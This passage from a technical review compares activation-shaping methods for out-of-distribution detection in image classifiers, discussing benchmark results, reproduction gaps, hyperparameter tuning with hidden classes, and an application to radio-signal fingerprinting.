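On CIFAR-10, ASH goes from two points better than energy to more than twelve points worse. On CIFAR-100, its gain of almost nine points shrinks to less than one point on far-OOD images and becomes a small loss on near-OOD images.

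The gain on CIFAR-100 hardly depends on LSUN-R, one of the six original test sets. Zhang and colleagues left this set out because its resized images contain visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Without it, the original average FPR95 is 68.0% for energy and 39.4% for ASH-S, compared with 68.5% and 41.4% when it is included.

The network is a more likely cause. Both tests include SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. With CIFAR-10 as ID, ASH-S raised AUROC on SVHN from 93.99% to 98.65% on the DenseNet. Mondal and colleagues tuned ASH in three ways on a ResNet-18 and got between 73% and 81%. ASH-S still beat energy on Djurisic and colleagues' DenseNet in a near-OOD test, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD. Guglielmo and Masana's activation profiles may explain part of the difference between networks, since OOD inputs had weaker top activations than ID inputs on the ResNet-18.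 A matching profile for the DenseNet would help test that explanation.

Even in the original tests, averages hid some failures. On Places365, ASH-S lowered AUROC from 91.64% to 88.34% when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, and from 77.72% to 71.62% when CIFAR-100 was.

There is a reproduction problem as well. Djurisic and colleagues reran ReAct on the original CIFAR tests and could not match the results that Sun and Li had published:

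| ID data | Energy, rerun FPR95 (%) | ReAct, published FPR95 (%) | ReAct, rerun FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.59 | 26.45 | 29.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.29 | 62.27 | 69.94 |

The rerun's energy figures are within 0.2 points of the published ones, so the networks and images were probably the same and the clipping probably differed, perhaps in its ceiling. In the rerun, clipping gives a worse FPR95 than plain energy on both datasets but improves AUROC by 0.3 and 0.8 points. Djurisic and colleagues kept the published figures in their main comparison, as most later papers have.

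### Familiar objects in unfamiliar pictures

All these tests use clean ID images. Full-spectrum detection, as Zhang and colleagues call it, adds altered or unusual pictures of the known classes to the ID set, and the detector should accept them. For ImageNet, they add ImageNet-C, which has corruptions such as blur; ImageNet-R, which has changes of style; and ImageNet-V2, a new sample of photographs.

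Most detectors lose more than 10% of their near-OOD AUROC. MSP's AUROC drops from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images. The scores apparently depend on an image's appearance as well as its content, so a blurred dog can get a score similar to that of an unknown animal.

*AdaSCALE* reports a consistent lead over its rivals in this setting too. Corrupted ID images could have been a problem for AdaSCALE, because it treats unstable activations as a sign of novelty and corruption might also make activations unstable. But its error rate could still be high, because the rivals it beats do so much worse in this setting.

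Whether the detector should accept all of these images is debatable, because the ResNet-50 labels only 54.35% of the expanded ID set correctly, compared with 76.18% of clean photographs. If the classifier would mislabel a corrupted image of a dog, rejecting the image may be safer. A fairer test might count rejections of correctly labelled and mislabelled images separately.

Training on distorted images, as AugMix does, helps somewhat. It raises MSP's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC to 63.14%. On clean images, AugMix raises ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. This four-point gain is larger than the 2.3 points that ASH adds to energy on the standard network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental details, which unfamiliar images can also contain.

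The benefit isn't general, though. When Xu and colleagues ran SCALE on an AugMix network, near-OOD AUROC was higher (83.55% against 81.36%), but near-OOD FPR95 was slightly worse and far-OOD AUROC was lower. PixMix, another augmentation method, cut ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 95.74% to 92.17%.

### Who chose the settings, and on what?

A user who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like has no direct way to choose a ceiling or a percentile. The developers of ReAct and VRA fell back on noise images. Djurisic and colleagues chose different percentiles for each dataset, apparently by looking at the test results:

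| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| ASH-B | 95 | 85 | 65 |
| ASH-S | 95 | 90 | 90 |

On ImageNet this choice overstates ASH-S's performance only slightly. On the original test, its FPR95 is 24.28% at p = 85, 22.80% at p = 90 and 25.97% at p = 95. Even at p = 70 it is 31.64%, far below the 58.41% of plain energy. The percentiles for ASH-B and ASH-P are much more widely spread, so a user moving to a new dataset would have less guidance in choosing one.

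OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for tuning, with 1,763 images held back from OpenImage-O for ImageNet and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories for CIFAR. Their classes don't overlap with those of the test images. Tuning on these images is fairer than tuning on the test set, but still generous, because each validation set comes from the same source as one of the test sets.

Tuning didn't prevent the losses on CIFAR-10. If the ceiling c is above every activation, ReAct is identical to plain energy, so an ideal choice of c could never do worse than energy. With p = 0, ASH-S multiplies every input's activations by the same constant, which also changes very little. Either the candidate settings didn't include values this mild, or harsher values did better on the validation images. A careful user would include "no shaping" among the candidate settings.

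### Tuning on classes the network has never seen

Hiding some of the known classes, the stand-in for OOD data that Mondal and colleagues propose, needs nothing but the classifier's own training data. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Pick M classes at random and train a new network on the remaining classes.
2. Repeat this with other random choices of M classes.
3. From each network's data, draw balanced samples of images from the kept and the hidden classes.
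4. Search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all these networks and samples.
5. Do all of this for several values of M, draw fresh samples, and keep the M with the best result.
6. Use the chosen settings on the original network, which knows all the classes.

For CIFAR-10 they tried M from 1 to 5 with ten random choices each, which makes 50 extra networks. For ImageNet-1k they hid six different numbers of classes, from 50 to 300, with five random choices for each.

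The table compares this with the two stand-ins, noise and adversarial images, this time on CIFAR. It gives AUROC for a ResNet-18, averaged over the six OpenOOD sets. The last column uses OpenOOD's validation photographs.

| ID data | Rule | Noise (%) | Adversarial images (%) | Hidden classes (%) | Real OOD photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReAct | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
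| CIFAR-10 | ASH | 77.9 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRA | 74.5 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | PLF | 86.0 | 87.6 | 89.3 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReAct | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ASH | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | VRA | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | PLF | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Of the three stand-ins, hidden classes clearly work best for VRA and PLF, and noise can work very badly for both. ASH gains nothing from hidden classes on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 it does better with adversarial images than with hidden classes.

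For a user, the comparison with no shaping at all matters more. In Zhang and colleagues' results, plain energy averages 90.0% on the same CIFAR-10 sets and 80.2% on the CIFAR-100 sets. On CIFAR-10, none of the four rules beats energy with any of the three stand-ins, though VRA and PLF beat it by one to two points when they can use real OOD photographs. On CIFAR-100, three of the rules beat energy by less than a point with hidden classes.

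The simple rules do better on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, energy averages 84.0% over the five OpenOOD sets, and ReAct beats that whichever stand-in for OOD data is used to tune it. ASH gets 87.6% when tuned with noise, 88.6% with adversarial images, 88.4% with hidden classes and 88.7% with real OOD photographs, so its single setting can be tuned almost as well there without real OOD data. VRA scores below plain energy when its thresholds are tuned with noise or adversarial images.

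Mondal and colleagues conclude that hidden classes can replace OOD photographs "without an appreciable performance loss". This is true of ReAct in most cases, but it overstates the results for the flexible rules. On ImageNet-1k, far-OOD AUROC drops from 94.89% to 91.85% for VRA and from 95.27% to 91.90% for PLF. For PLF, this means the share of wrongly ordered ID-OOD pairs rises from about 5% to 8%, although its near-OOD AUROC improves by 1.3 points. This pattern makes sense because hidden ImageNet classes resemble near-OOD images much more than they resemble textures. Mondal and colleagues also write that their method gives the best PLF result on all five ImageNet-1k test sets, but their table shows this for only three.

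Step 5 also has a weakness. Each value of M creates a different detection problem, so the M with the highest AUROC may be the one whose hidden classes are easiest to detect. On ImageNet-200, the procedure hid ten classes for both ASH and PLF, which was the worst of the four options on the real test sets. This lowered AUROC by only about 0.9 points in each case, so the choice of M isn't critical.

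The extra training is a bigger obstacle. Mondal and colleagues say each experiment takes roughly half an hour on a workstation, which seems too short to include training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They acknowledge that the method would take a lot of computation for large language models and for tasks such as segmentation. Someone with a downloaded network but no training data couldn't use it.

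### Rules with little or nothing to tune

The other option is to avoid settings that need tuning. OptFS and RAS need only in-distribution images. AdaSCALE still tunes one setting for each case and keeps the others fixed.

In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, RAS had an FPR95 about seven points higher than SCALE's on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, but it avoided SCALE's large losses on CIFAR-10, even though SCALE used validation images. For someone who can't test a detector on realistic OOD inputs, RAS's smaller but steadier gain seems the better choice, at least on convolutional networks like these.

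### Radio signals and text

Nearly all the evidence comes from photographs. An exception is *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026), which uses radio signals. RF fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the marks that small hardware imperfections leave on its signal. A classifier trained on authorised transmitters will identify an intruder as one of them, just as an image classifier with no "none of these" option will assign a known class to an unfamiliar image.

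They applied ReAct, VRA and PLF to POWDER, a public dataset of radio signals, and tuned them on hidden transmitters as described above. The methods performed about as well as when tuned on real OOD signals, and much better than when tuned on the other stand-ins. This is encouraging for the tuning method, because representative signals from unknown transmitters are hard to collect in advance. However, the main comparison is between ways of tuning, so it remains unclear how much shaping improves on plain energy for radio data.

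Mondal and Sundaramoorthi also define OOD differently from full-spectrum detection. If a known transmitter's signal changes, for example because of a different receiver, they want the detector to flag it, since the classifier may no longer be reliable. In full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept the altered input. The same behaviour could therefore pass one test and fail the other, so a user has to decide which of the two errors matters before these scores are of much use.

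There is very little to report for text. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi cite work by Jelenić and colleagues (2024) as an application to language processing, but give no results from it.
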